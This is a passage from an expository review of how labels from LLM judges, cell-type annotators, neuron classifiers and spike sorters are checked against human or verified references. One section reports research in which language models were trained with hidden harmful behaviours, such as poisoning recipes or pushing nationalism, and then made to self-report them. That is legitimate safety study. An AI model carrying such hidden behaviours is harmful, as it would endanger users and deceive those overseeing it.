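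They chose the items so that each of the judge's possible verdicts was about equally common. This makes rare verdicts easier to assess, but kappa could be quite different on the benchmark's natural mix, as the transcript example shows. They acknowledge this and say the figures apply only to the validation sample.

A human yardstick is only as good as the humans. Careless raters agree poorly with one another, which lowers the bar for the judge.

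### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two kappas by eye doesn't establish how close they need to be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether using the model is at least as good as recruiting another human annotator, after accounting for the cost of human work. The test requires at least three human annotators, and they suggest using 50 to 100 items.

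The test first sets one person aside. For each item, it scores how well that person's label and the model's label each match the labels of the remaining people. When the labels are categories, the score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. The test then counts how often the model and the person each scored at least as well as the other, so a tie counts for both.

Suppose a model and a person each label the same 100 items. The model matches the other labelers better on 12 items, the person matches them better on 18, and the two tie on 70. The model does at least as well as the person on 82% of the items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 88%, so the person is ahead by 6 percentage points.

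The test allows the model to be somewhat worse because it is cheaper. The size of this allowance, ε, is 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. A t-test then checks whether the person's lead is reliably smaller than ε:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the average lead, 0.06, and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, about 0.55. If the person is an expert, t is −2.56 and the p-value is about 0.006, so the model "wins" against that person. If the person is a crowd worker, t is −0.73 and the p-value is about 0.23, so the model does not win.

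The test repeats this comparison for each person. Running several tests makes a win by chance more likely, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a standard correction that requires smaller p-values. The model passes if it still wins against at least half of the people.

The choice of ε matters a lot. In the example, the same data give opposite results depending on who the human labelers are, and the test is most lenient when the labelers are experts, whose tasks are often the ones where mistakes matter most. A model can also pass while being slightly worse than most of the labelers. That may be a reasonable trade-off, but anyone reporting a pass should also report ε.

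Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method, but the results varied within a single dataset. In a task about images of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about color, such as whether there was a bluish glow, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Passing on one question is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass on another, even for the same images.

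They also propose ranking models by the average share of items on which a model does at least as well as the person set aside. This score usually ranks models much as accuracy or correlation does. On a set of ratings of text summaries, however, Mistral-v3 scored highest even though its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones. GPT-4o scored lower, with a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some ratings being much more common than others, so uneven classes are a problem for this measure too.

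When the labels are categories, a model that always gives the majority's label provably gets a perfect score on the test. A model therefore can't raise its score by being right when most labelers are wrong.

Setting people aside one at a time works best with a small group who each label many items. Many datasets instead have hundreds of people who label a few items each, or don't record who gave which label. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for such data. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, computes Krippendorff's alpha, swaps one human label per item for the model's, and computes alpha again. By default, the test allows the swap to increase disagreement by up to 10%. If alpha among the humans is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and can rise to 0.44, so the model passes if alpha after the swap is reliably above 0.56.

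With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha among the human labelers was 0.90, and swapping in the best model's labels cut it to 0.61.

One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, has separate correct labels, so it can show whether passing is related to accuracy. The average person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works on a task where people are nearly always right, but it is less informative about tasks where they often aren't. Omar and colleagues note that the test can't detect errors that the model shares with the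 humans. They also advise against using it when human alpha is below 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1.

A model can pass an agreement test across all human raters and still agree poorly with some groups of them. On a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

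Trying many models and prompts also makes a lucky pass more likely. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) used the original test on models that grade students' answers in economics and medicine. It tested 5,787 combinations, an average of 56 for each of the 103 grading criteria. Overall, 42% of the combinations passed, but 90 of the criteria had at least one that passed. Some of those 90 may have had a pass only by chance, and retesting each criterion's winning combination on new answers would show which.

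### Validating the final label

Many published labels depend on several decisions in sequence, and the final label can be poor even when each decision looks fine on its own. If a label depends on three steps that are each right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three steps are right only 73% of the time.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained small add-ons that get models to describe their own hidden behaviors, such as slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. One LLM judge decided whether each description matched the true behavior. A second judge sorted the matches into narrow ones, such as those about poisonous recipes, and broad ones, such as those about giving harmful advice in general. Other judging steps sorted the failures, mainly to find descriptions of behaviors that the model didn't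 have.

Kutsyk and Zieliński validated the final labels because most of the individual decisions could be right while their combination was wrong. They gave samples to six raters (four people and two language models) who didn't see the judges' verdicts. The kappa between the judges and the raters' majority was 0.53 for whether a description matched, 0.38 for whether a failed description was made up, and 0.15 for broad versus narrow.

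The raters upheld only about 30% of the "broad" labels. For one model, the judges had labeled 420 of 500 descriptions as broad, and the raters' verdicts would reduce that count to between 110 and 150. Part of the disagreement came from the first step. In 23% of their ratings, the raters said that the description didn't report the true behavior at all, although the first judge had accepted all of those descriptions. The second judge was instructed to assume that the first had been right. If the raters had received the same instructions, they could not have reported these errors.

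The mistakes also reversed a comparison between methods. One model had learned to bring up German nationalism, and the judges counted 37 broad descriptions of this from an older method and 13 from the new one. Correcting for the raters' verdicts changed the counts to about 4 and 11, which put the new method ahead. The new method still invented fewer behaviors overall, but the older method's rate fell from twice the new method's to between 1.3 and 1.7 times. These corrections are rough. Some rest on about seven descriptions per verdict, and one of the raters was the paper's first author.

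Kutsyk and Zieliński used this check to correct the rates for single descriptions, but not the headline rates for questions. They sampled five descriptions for each question and counted the question as a success if any of the five matched. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of descriptions, about 23% of questions with no true match will still count as successes (1 − 0.95⁵).

The scientific-laws benchmark has a similar gap. Its 92% agreement on validity was measured on 892 individual checks, such as whether a formula ever gives an impossible negative value. But the published score is the share of checks a formula passes, and it drops to zero if the judge decides the formula cheats, for instance by storing a table of answers. One wrong verdict on cheating can therefore distort the score far more than one would expect from the agreement rate.

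### Studies that skip the human check

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined how often researchers check their LLM judges. It covers 33 papers from a large archive of language research, all using LLM judges in multilingual settings or for languages with little training data. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. The other ten (30%) give no evidence that the judge was right. Eight of those report no check, and two report only whether the judge was consistent with itself.

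The count of 23 may be too favorable, because it includes papers that checked their judge in only one language. One group built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a suitable dataset already existed and the judge's reliability was probably least in doubt. Three of the eight papers without any check used judges on languages with little training data. One of these treated a judge's preferences as correct labels across 18 languages, including Yorùbá and Telugu. Studies that test judges in such languages tend to find them less reliable. These figures come from a small sample in one field, so the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower.

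### Cell types named from gene expression

In biology, one line of work on LLM labels relies on agreement with people. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in each of thousands of cells. Software groups cells with similar activity into clusters, and an expert names each cluster by comparing its most active genes with "marker" genes known from particular cell types. Naming clusters this way is slow, and the expert's label is usually the only one there is.

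Hou and Ji (2024), in *Assessing GPT-4 for cell type annotation in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, used GPT-4, now a very old model, to label clusters of cells by type. Their software, GPTCelltype, sent GPT-4 the name of the tissue and typically the ten genes that best distinguished the cluster, and asked for a cell type. They compared the answers with the expert labels from the original studies, in ten datasets covering five species. A full match scored 1, a partial match 0.5, and anything else 0. For example, "fibroblast" was a partial match when the expert label was "stromal cell", a broader category. In most studies and tissues, GPT-4 fully or partially matched the expert label for over 75% of cell types.

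Giving half credit for labels in the right family makes the average score hard to interpret. A score of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the labels match exactly and the rest are in the wrong family, or that 20% match exactly and 80% are only in the right family. The second result might be fine for a rough map of a tissue but would be useless to someone studying one kind of T cell.

Hou and Ji also measured GPT-4's reliability and found that it gave the same answer for the same genes 85% of the time, and that two versions of GPT-4 agreed with a kappa of 0.65. They warn that GPT-4 may have seen the older datasets in training, so some of the agreement could come from a shared source.

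Later systems added more steps but kept the same kind of reference label. CASSIA divides the work among several LLM agents, including one that proposes a label, one that checks it and one that scores it. Its website, *CASSIA Benchmark*, compares models on 100 cell types from five sets of tissue, using another agent to judge how similar each label is to a "gold standard". According to the site, its developers corrected some clear errors in that standard, and the models' true accuracy is probably higher than their scores. That may be so, but if people look for errors only where a model disagrees with the standard, they can raise its score while missing any errors the two share.

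*CellTypeAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model suggest three candidate cell types, then picks the one whose marker genes are most active in a database of over 41 million cells. For one cluster from human fat tissue, the model suggested fibroblast, pericyte and adipocyte, and the database pointed to pericyte, matching the expert's label. The label therefore rests on real measurements as well as the model's memory. But the database covers 257 earlier studies, and its cell types are also labels that somebody assigned. The final test, on 303 cell types, again measured agreement with the original studies.

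*CellMaster* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Hou and Ji's scoring to evaluate another recent system, and reports an average score of 0.602 over nine datasets, 0.071 better than the best rival on each. When experts could guide the system, its lead grew to 18.6 percentage points. The experts may well have corrected real mistakes, but they may also have steered the labels toward the names and level of detail that experts prefer, which would raise agreement with other experts even if the labels were no more accurate. *LLM4Cell* (Dip, Zafor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 58 models for single-cell biology and found that evaluation practices remain fragmented, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

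When a model's label for a cell cluster differs from an expert's, either label may be wrong. The two labels may also be different names for the same cells, or one may be more specific. Or the cluster may contain two cell types, so that each label is partly right.

Hou and Ji followed up one group of mismatches. Experts had labeled some clusters "stromal cells", a category that includes fibroblasts, osteoblasts and chondrocytes, while GPT-4 had labeled them fibroblasts or osteoblasts. Fibroblasts and osteoblasts make type I collagen, and chondrocytes make type II. In the disputed clusters, the type I genes were much more active than the type II genes, as expected if GPT-4 was right. Hou and Ji take this as a sign that GPT-4's labels were more accurate than the experts', although they had lost points in the scoring. The evidence makes chondrocytes unlikely, but it doesn't distinguish fibroblasts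 from osteoblasts, since both make type I collagen. Confirming GPT-4's exact labels would take another marker or a different kind of measurement.

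## Checking neuron types against a stronger measurement

For some neurons, researchers can make a second measurement that establishes the cell's type more directly than an expert can from the original recording. Because this measurement is slow and works on few cells, they use it to build a small set of neurons with trustworthy labels, measure a classifier's accuracy on that set, and then run the classifier on all the others. This gives an accuracy figure instead of a rate of agreement, but the figure may not hold for the unverified neurons.

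### Why a recording hides the cell type

A Neuropixels probe is a thin silicon device with 384 channels that record the spikes of many neurons at once from outside the cells. Software sorts these spikes into "units", each of which should be a single neuron. For each unit, the researcher has the shape and timing of its spikes and their position along the probe. But a neuron's type depends mostly on its genes, its form, its connections and the chemical it releases, none of which the probe detects directly. The recorded spike shape also varies with the cell's distance from the probe, the angle of its electric field and the background noise, so two neurons of the same type can produce quite different recordings.

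The traditional shortcut for identifying a neuron's type in the cortex is to measure the width of its spike. Wei, Nandi and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between in vitro, in vivo and in silico cell classes*, recorded 1,204 units in the visual cortex of mice and found two clusters, 281 units with narrow spikes and 923 with wide ones. The narrow units also fired more than twice as often. The clustering shows that there are two groups of spikes, but it doesn't establish that the narrow units are inhibitory and the wide ones excitatory. Wei and colleagues note that some studies found a simple match between these groups and cell types, while others found a more complicated one.

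### Making one type of neuron respond to light

The stronger measurement is optotagging, which identifies neurons by their genes. Researchers give one genetic type of neuron a light-sensitive protein, usually channelrhodopsin-2, which makes the cell fire when blue light reaches it.

A tagged neuron can excite its untagged neighbors, so a response to light does not prove that a neuron has the protein. Beau and colleagues therefore accepted a neuron only if it responded within 10 milliseconds and still did so after they applied drugs that block synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. With synapses blocked, only neurons that react directly to the light should respond.

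Under the drug blockade, 97 neurons kept their response, but another 28 that had responded within 10 milliseconds lost it. Some of those 28 had responded in only 2 or 3 milliseconds. If Beau and colleagues had relied on speed alone, 28 of these 125 neurons (22%) would have entered the reference set because of an indirect response. Some may still have belonged to the intended type, but their response to the light did not establish that.

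The drugs had to soak down from the surface of the brain, and a neuron they had not reached could still respond to light indirectly. Beau and colleagues therefore also required evidence that the blockade had worked at the neuron's depth or below it. One sign was that another neuron at that depth or below lost its response to light. Another was the loss of a small late wave often seen in the spikes of mossy fibers, which carry signals into the cerebellum. The cells that these fibers excite produce the wave, so it disappears when the synapses stop working. The third sign was a marked change in a neuron's firing pattern, which usually became more regular.

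In one experiment, a mouse had the light-sensitive protein in its mossy fibers, and six units responded quickly to light. Three lost their response under the drugs. Two kept theirs and had spikes shaped like those of mossy fibers, but their late waves had not disappeared, so the drugs had probably not reached them. Beau and colleagues accepted only the sixth, which kept its response while two neurons beside or just below it lost theirs. The two units with late waves may well have been mossy fibers. Rejecting them is sensible when the aim is a reference set without mistakes, but it also means the verified neurons are not a random sample.

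### A library of 202 units

Every unit also had to pass checks that its spikes came from one cell. A neuron cannot fire twice within about 0.8 milliseconds, so spikes closer together than that indicate noise or a second neuron. Beau and colleagues discarded stretches of recording with more than 5% of such violations, and stretches in which they estimated that more than 5% of the spikes were too small to detect. They kept a unit only if at least three minutes of good recording remained.

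Purkinje cells can be identified without light-tagging. They fire frequent "simple" spikes and, about once a second, a "complex" spike, after which the simple spikes pause for 10 to 50 milliseconds. The team found 62 cells with this pause and counted each cell's simple and complex spikes as separate units, for a total of 124. The classifier handles one unit at a time, so its input never includes the pause used to establish the label. Adding the 97 light-tagged neurons brought the total to 221. The team removed 5 that failed a final quality check and 14 whose layer was ambiguous, which left 202.

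The table compares the mix of neuron types in the library with the mix in two large sets of unlabeled recordings. Beau and colleagues estimated the mix in the unlabeled recordings by running the finished classifier on them.

| Type of unit | Verified units | Share of library | Estimated share, mice | Estimated share, monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purkinje cell, simple spikes | 69 | 34% | 11% | 23% |
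| Purkinje cell, complex spikes | 58 | 29% | 39% | 26% |
| Molecular layer interneuron | 27 | 13% | 11% | 5% |
| Golgi cell | 18 | 9% | 9% | 37% |
| Mossy fiber | 30 | 15% | 30% | 9% |

The library and the new recordings contain different mixes of neuron types, so the average accuracy on the library would not predict the average on new recordings, even if the accuracy for each type stayed the same. It is better to look at the accuracy for each type separately.

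Granule cells are missing from the table. They are among the smallest neurons in the brain, and 82 recordings aimed at them produced only three usable units, too few to train on. The classifier therefore has no "granule cell" output and must either mislabel any granule cell in a new recording or leave it unlabeled. The same goes for the cerebellum's rarer cell types. Tests on the library can't show how often this happens, because the library contains no such cells.

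### How the accuracy figure came about

Beau and colleagues first trained two networks on 3,090 unlabeled units to compress spike shape and spike timing into ten numbers each. The timing data give the chance that a neuron fires again at each delay after a spike, calculated separately for ten levels of its firing rate so that busy and quiet periods can be compared. The classifier takes these twenty numbers and the neuron's tissue layer as input. The team chose the classifier's design without looking at its performance on the library, which reduces the risk of tuning it to those cells.

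To estimate accuracy, they trained the classifier on 201 units, had it label the one left out, and repeated this for all 202. They did this ten times per unit from different random starting points and averaged the probabilities. A label counted only if its probability was more than twice that of the runner-up. For example, a Golgi cell label would count if the probabilities were 0.60 for Golgi cell and 0.25 for mossy fiber (a ratio of 2.4), but not if they were 0.50 and 0.30 (1.7).

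The headline accuracy of over 95% is for units that passed this threshold. More than 90% of the Purkinje and mossy fiber units passed, and nearly all of their labels were right. Only 14 of the 18 Golgi cells (78%) and 20 of the interneurons (74%) passed, and all of their labels were right. But with so few cells, these results are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 77% for Golgi cells and 83% for interneurons (the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals). Without the threshold, accuracy still exceeded 90% for every type.

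The blockade test was also useful here, because the classifier performed worse when the team trained it on every light-activated unit, whether or not the blockade had worked.

Accuracy will probably be somewhat lower elsewhere. Leaving out one neuron at a time keeps other neurons from the same mouse and laboratory in the training data, which makes the test easier than labeling cells from a new animal. In some of the mice, particularly those meant for tagging Golgi cells, the light-sensitive protein also appeared in other types of cell, so Beau and colleagues used the layer to settle which type a responding neuron was. They then gave the layer to the classifier as an input. Without it, the classifier had more trouble telling Golgi cells from certain interneurons. The layer is a legitimate clue, since the two types are found in different layers, but using it makes the high score for Golgi cells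 weaker evidence that they can be identified from their spikes alone.

### Recordings from other laboratories and from monkeys

Beau and colleagues next ran the classifier on mouse recordings from another laboratory and on monkey recordings that experts had also already labeled. The classifier agreed with the experts on almost all the units that passed the threshold. But nobody had tagged these neurons with light, so for most of them this result measures agreement rather than accuracy.

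The mouse experts also relied on much the same evidence as the classifier. They called a unit an interneuron if it was in the molecular layer and fired more than five times a second, and a Golgi cell if it was in the granule cell layer with broad spikes and fairly regular firing. A classifier that uses layer, spike shape and timing could easily produce the same labels as these rules, even for cells where the rules are wrong.

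The monkey labels are better evidence. The experts assigned them before the mouse library existed, so its results could not have influenced them. The experts accepted an interneuron only if its spikes quickly inhibited a known Purkinje cell, and the classifier has no information about connections. They accepted a mossy fiber only if it showed the late wave. These strict rules make the labels more trustworthy, but they also select the clearest examples, so agreement might be lower on the cells the experts left unlabeled. In both species, only the Purkinje cells with the characteristic pause have an established identity, so the comparison measures accuracy only for them. The classifier did well on these cells.

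Other researchers have started to use the classifier. *Neural circuits encode prior knowledge of temporal statistics* lowered the confidence threshold from 2 to 1.5, which labels more cells but also produces more mistakes. It cross-checked the Purkinje cells and described the other types as "putative", which seems right, since nobody has measured the accuracy of those labels in those recordings.

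### Excitatory and inhibitory cells in the cortex

Beau and colleagues do not expect their classifier to work outside the cerebellum, because neurons in different brain areas have different properties. Su and El-Shamayleh add that training a classifier on mouse neurons and using it to label monkey neurons may work in the cerebellum, where cell types are very similar across species, but may not work in the cortex. Instead, they tagged neurons directly in V4, an area of the macaque visual cortex.

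They delivered the light-sensitive protein with viruses designed to switch it on in only one type of neuron. In earlier studies, 91% to 100% of the neurons reached by the excitatory version were of the right type, as were 86% to 93% of those reached by the inhibitory version. At those rates, four to eight of the 60 "inhibitory" neurons were really something else. Su and El-Shamayleh also did not block synapses. They repeated their comparisons using only neurons that responded within 5 milliseconds and got similar results. This helps, but the indirect responses at 2 or 3 milliseconds in the mouse cerebellum suggest that a fast response is not conclusive evidence of a direct one.

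The median spike width was 0.27 milliseconds for excitatory neurons and 0.21 for inhibitory ones, but the widths overlapped considerably, so the spike-shape classifier reached only 63% accuracy. Mistakes in the tags can explain little of this low accuracy. If 10% of the tags were wrong at random, a classifier with a true accuracy of 66% would score 63%.

The problem is worse in ordinary recordings, because about 80% of cortical neurons are excitatory, whereas the study tagged nearly equal numbers of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Suppose the classifier labels 63% of each type correctly. Among 1,000 neurons, it would correctly label 126 of the 200 inhibitory ones, but it would also label 296 of the 800 excitatory ones as inhibitory. Only 30% of its "inhibitory" labels would be correct.

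Spike shape looked far more reliable in a study of mice, *Cortical Pyramidal and Parvalbumin Cells Exhibit Distinct Spatiotemporal Extracellular Electric Potentials* (Sukman and Stark, 2022). Pyramidal cells, which are excitatory, had a median spike width of 0.77 milliseconds, compared with 0.29 for parvalbumin cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. A randomly chosen pyramidal cell would have a wider spike than a randomly chosen parvalbumin cell about 98% of the time.

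The difference in species may explain part of the contrast with macaques, and so may the choice of cells. Most of the mouse neurons came from the hippocampus, and the mouse study covered only one kind of inhibitory neuron, while the virus used in macaques reached most kinds. Sukman and Stark also discarded 458 of their 980 well-isolated units (47%) because neither light nor connections to other cells gave them a clear label. Near-perfect accuracy on the rest is little evidence of how well the classifier would do on the discarded units, and anyone who uses it on a new recording will want labels for cells like those too.

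### One method on several datasets

*HIPPIE* shows how much one method's results vary between datasets. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each cell type so that common types don't dominate. For each row, the researchers trained and tested the classifier on different neurons from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Neurons | Types | Main source of reference labels | Chance | *HIPPIE* |
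|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cerebellum | 101 | 4 | Light or Purkinje pause | 0.25 | 0.949 |
| Mouse somatosensory cortex | 224 | 5 | Light | 0.20 | 0.914 |
| Macaque cerebellum | 668 | 5 | Experts | 0.20 | 0.679 |
| Mouse auditory cortex | 285 | 3 | Light | 0.33 | 0.569 |

In the auditory cortex, where the task was to separate excitatory neurons from two kinds of inhibitory neuron, even the best rival method reached only 0.657. A laboratory that tested only on the first dataset would miss this and could conclude that the problem was nearly solved. The high score in the somatosensory cortex is also harder to interpret, because *HIPPIE* used layer information there and four of the five "types" are defined partly by layer, such as "layer 4 excitatory".

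The macaque score measures agreement with experts. Beau and colleagues' classifier agreed with experts much more often on monkey recordings, but it could use each cell's layer and leave difficult cells unlabeled.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the macaque neurons and tested them on the mouse cerebellum, using the four types found in both datasets. *HIPPIE* scored 0.65, or 0.70 with the more detailed timing data that Beau and colleagues had used, and a rival method called NEMO scored 0.72. All three scores are well above chance but far below the 0.949 that *HIPPIE* reached when trained on mice. Without earlier training on unlabeled recordings, *HIPPIE*'s score fell to 0.40. Because the mouse labels are verified, this test measures accuracy in the new species, which the expert-labeled monkey test could not do for most cell types. But it can't separate the loss caused by differences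 between species from the loss caused by mistakes in the monkey labels. That would require some verified monkey neurons.

Beau and colleagues report "impressive similarity" between the spikes and firing patterns of each cell type in mice and monkeys. But *HIPPIE*, using recordings from the same laboratories, describes the Golgi cell's spike as narrow and symmetric in macaques and broad with two phases in mice. Differences in how the teams processed the recordings may explain some of this disagreement, but it is still a reason not to rely on a visual comparison when deciding whether a library will transfer.

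### The same mistake in two fly brains

Researchers have seen a transfer failure clearly in fruit flies, because other methods had already established the right answer. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to predict from electron microscope images which of six neurotransmitters a synapse releases. People cannot reliably do this for insect synapses. The reference labels came from genetic and antibody tests on 356 cell types, matched by shape to neurons in two imaged brains.

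On one of these brains, the network was right for 87% of individual synapses and, after a vote across each neuron's synapses, for 94% of neurons. If errors at different synapses were independent, a vote across more than 30 synapses would almost always be right. The errors must therefore cluster in particular neurons, where voting does not help.

Kenyon cells, which are involved in memory, are one such cluster. They release acetylcholine, but the network predicted dopamine. Eckstein and colleagues had left them out of the training data because their synapses look unusual. The error appeared in both brains, although they came from different flies and were imaged with different microscopes. The predictions for the two brains matched for 95% of the 2,626 cell types compared, so the labels were highly reliable, but a repeated mistake also counts as a match. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain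 Connectome of Drosophila* overwrote the predictions for about 1,600 Kenyon cells with the known transmitter. This correction is possible only for cells whose transmitter has already been identified another way.

Researchers can sometimes detect a transfer problem without knowing the right label for any single cell. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* examined predictions for another group missing from the training data, the neurons that carry commands from the fly's brain to its nerve cord. The network labeled 68.4% of them as releasing acetylcholine, compared with 38% in earlier laboratory tests. If the laboratory figure is right for these neurons, at least 30% of the labels are wrong. This comparison is easy to make wherever someone knows roughly how common each type should be. Matching totals would not show that the individual labels were right, though,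 because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

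## Building test cases whose labels are known

When verified items are scarce, researchers can make some. Someone who simulates a brain recording knows which neuron fired every spike, because the simulation assigns each spike to a neuron. Someone who trains a language model to invent citations has good reason to believe that it does. Researchers can then measure a labeler's accuracy by counting how many of these items it labels correctly. But the items may differ from natural ones in ways that affect the labeler, and sometimes they lack the intended property.

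### Simulated, hybrid and paired recordings

This approach is well developed for spike sorters, the programs that label each recorded spike with the neuron that fired it, before anyone names the neuron's type. A sorter may miss spikes, mix up two neurons, or split one neuron's spikes between two labels. A common score for how well it recovered a neuron is

accuracy = correct spikes / (correct spikes + missed spikes + wrongly added spikes)

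If a neuron fired 1,000 times, and the sorter found 900 of those spikes but also assigned the neuron 200 that came from elsewhere, the sorter's accuracy is 900 / (900 + 100 + 200), or 75%. Its recall (also called sensitivity) is 90%. Its precision, the share of the spikes it assigned to the neuron that belong there, is 82%.

Calculating these numbers requires a recording in which somebody knows when at least one neuron fired. There are three common kinds.

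| Recording | How researchers get it | Neurons with known spikes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | A program generates everything | All | Noise and firing may be unrealistic |
| Hybrid | They add spikes to a real recording | Only the added ones | Added spikes may not behave like real ones |
| Paired | A second electrode records one cell directly | Usually one | Slow to collect, so there are few |

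Simulations can reveal errors that don't show in a sorter's average accuracy. *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?* (Garcia, Buccino and Yger, 2022) used simulated half-hour recordings of 20 model neurons around a probe with 32 electrodes. Most of the sorters tested had an average accuracy of about 0.95. But when two neurons with similar spike shapes fired at almost the same moment, every sorter missed some spikes. Even when the shapes were different, only a few sorters performed well on these overlapping spikes. These losses matter a lot for studying whether neurons fire together. A paired recording could not have measured them properly, because it gives the true spike times of only one of the two neurons.

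In a hybrid recording, the background noise, the other neurons and the slow drift of the probe through the tissue are all real. Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues used this method in *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* to compare two versions of Kilosort, the most widely used sorter for Neuropixels probes. To avoid changing any recording much, they added ten neurons at a time to 96 real recordings, repeating this until they had 4,800 known neurons. Kilosort4 found at least a rough match for 3,652 of them and Kilosort2.5 for 3,046. For neurons that both versions found, Kilosort4 tended to recover more of the spikes but also added slightly more wrong ones.

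The added neurons fired at random, about 15 times a second, independently of their neighbors, and their spike shapes did not come from the brain region of the recording. Buccino and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether more realistic neurons would change the results. The added spikes also have to move with the tissue as it drifts, so the researchers estimate its motion with a program and shift the spikes to match. If the estimate is wrong, the added neurons drift differently from the real ones. A sorter that relied on the same program would also have an unfair advantage.

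Simulation allows a cleaner test of drift because a researcher can have the same neurons fire the same spikes with and without it. In recent simulations of this kind, every sorter did much worse with drift, even after software corrected for the motion.

### Rankings that depend on the data

*SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (Magland and colleagues, 2020) tested ten sorters on 650 recordings from eleven laboratories, with about 35,000 known neurons. The five main sets of paired recordings contain 174 recordings with one known neuron each, so nearly all of the 35,000 are simulated. In one paired set, only 11 neurons had a strong enough signal for any sorter to find. Wrongly splitting or merging a single neuron could change a sorter's average on that set by 0.05, enough to decide which sorter came first.

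No sorter was the most accurate on every kind of data. KiloSort2 had higher average accuracy than the original KiloSort, especially on paired recordings, but on simulated recordings the original often recovered more neurons with accuracy above 0.8. A laboratory could therefore prefer either one, depending on the type of recording and the score it used.

One set in the collection has labels only from people who sorted the spikes by hand, not ground truth. Klusta, an older sorter that was well behind on most of the other sets, found the most neurons with accuracy above 0.8 on this one. Klusta may group spikes much as those people did. MountainSort4 had the best average accuracy on the same set, but its developers had used data from that source while building it.

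The scoring method also hides some errors. Magland and colleagues compared each known neuron with the sorted unit that matched it best and ignored the other units, so false neurons did not lower a sorter's score. Paired recordings have to be scored this way, since an unmatched unit may be a real neuron that nobody recorded directly. In a simulation, all the neurons are known, so researchers can count the false ones a sorter reports. Garcia and colleagues did so and found that Kilosort 2 returned more false neurons than well-detected ones.

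Known labels can also show which simpler checks are worth using. In a recording without known labels, neuroscientists often judge a unit by how far its spikes stand out from the noise and how often two spikes come impossibly close together. On one simulated dataset, both measures predicted the accuracy of units from a sorter called IronClust. For KiloSort2 and MountainSort4, only the firing rate did. Discarding units with too many impossibly short intervals may therefore improve the output of one sorter but not another. This result comes from a single simulation, so it would be worth repeating on data that resemble the laboratory's own.

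### Stability tests

Researchers can also test a sorter on the very recording they care about, without knowing any of the labels, by checking whether the labels survive small changes to the data. Barnett, Magland and Greengard (2015), in *Validation of neural spike sorting algorithms without ground-truth information*, propose several such tests. Each one sorts the spikes twice and compares the results, one label at a time:

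stability = 2 × spikes with the label in both runs / (spikes with it in run 1 + spikes with it in run 2)

If a label covers 1,000 spikes in one run and 800 in the other, with 720 in common, its stability is (2 × 720) / (1,000 + 800), or 80%. Barnett and colleagues argue that an unstable label is almost certainly inaccurate, so stability sets an upper limit on accuracy, though a stable label can still be wrong.

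Rerunning a spike sorter on the same data is a weak test. In one recording from a rat's brain, the sorter split the spikes into eight groups, and all eight were close to 100% stable on a rerun. Barnett and colleagues then divided the spikes into thirds, sorted two of the thirds separately, and used each result to label the last third. The stability of four groups fell to between 70% and 90%.

This stronger test can fail too. Barnett and colleagues took spikes that formed three clearly separate groups and told the sorter to find four, so it cut the largest group into two nearly equal parts. Comparing the labels with the correct grouping, using the same formula, gave a score of 0.70 for that group. Yet the two wrong labels were about 87% stable, and 98.5% stable with 100 times as many spikes. The extra data made the labels more reliable but no more valid, because the sorter put the false boundary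 in the same place each time. In theory, this instability shrinks with the square root of the number of spikes, so 100 times the data should cut it from 13% to about 1.3%, close to the observed 1.5%.

Barnett and colleagues exposed the mistake with a different disturbance, adding to each spike the noise from another spike with the same label. Spikes near the false boundary then crossed it, and stability was about 75% regardless of the number of spikes. But the method misses some errors. When they set the sorter to find only four neurons in the rat recording, which clearly contained more, all four labels were very stable.

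### Functions with known descriptions

Interpretability researchers can make test cases too. In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues released FIND, a benchmark for systems that describe parts of neural networks in words. They built functions that resemble such parts, some working on numbers and some on text, each with a known description. A language model could try inputs, look at the outputs and propose its own description.

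In an invented example, a function squares its input, except between 3 and 5, where it returns zero. The label "squares its input" is mostly right but misses the exception. The language models in FIND made this sort of mistake and tended to capture the overall behavior but miss local details. With a real neuron, a researcher might never learn that the label had missed an exception.

A similar test works for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A researcher can make a list of directions, generate artificial activity by adding together a few of them at a time, train an SAE on the result and count how many of the directions it recovers. Failure would be a bad sign, since the data are about as favorable to the method as data can be. Success would be less informative, because the data are built from a list of separate directions and real networks may not represent concepts that way.

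### Models with planted behaviors

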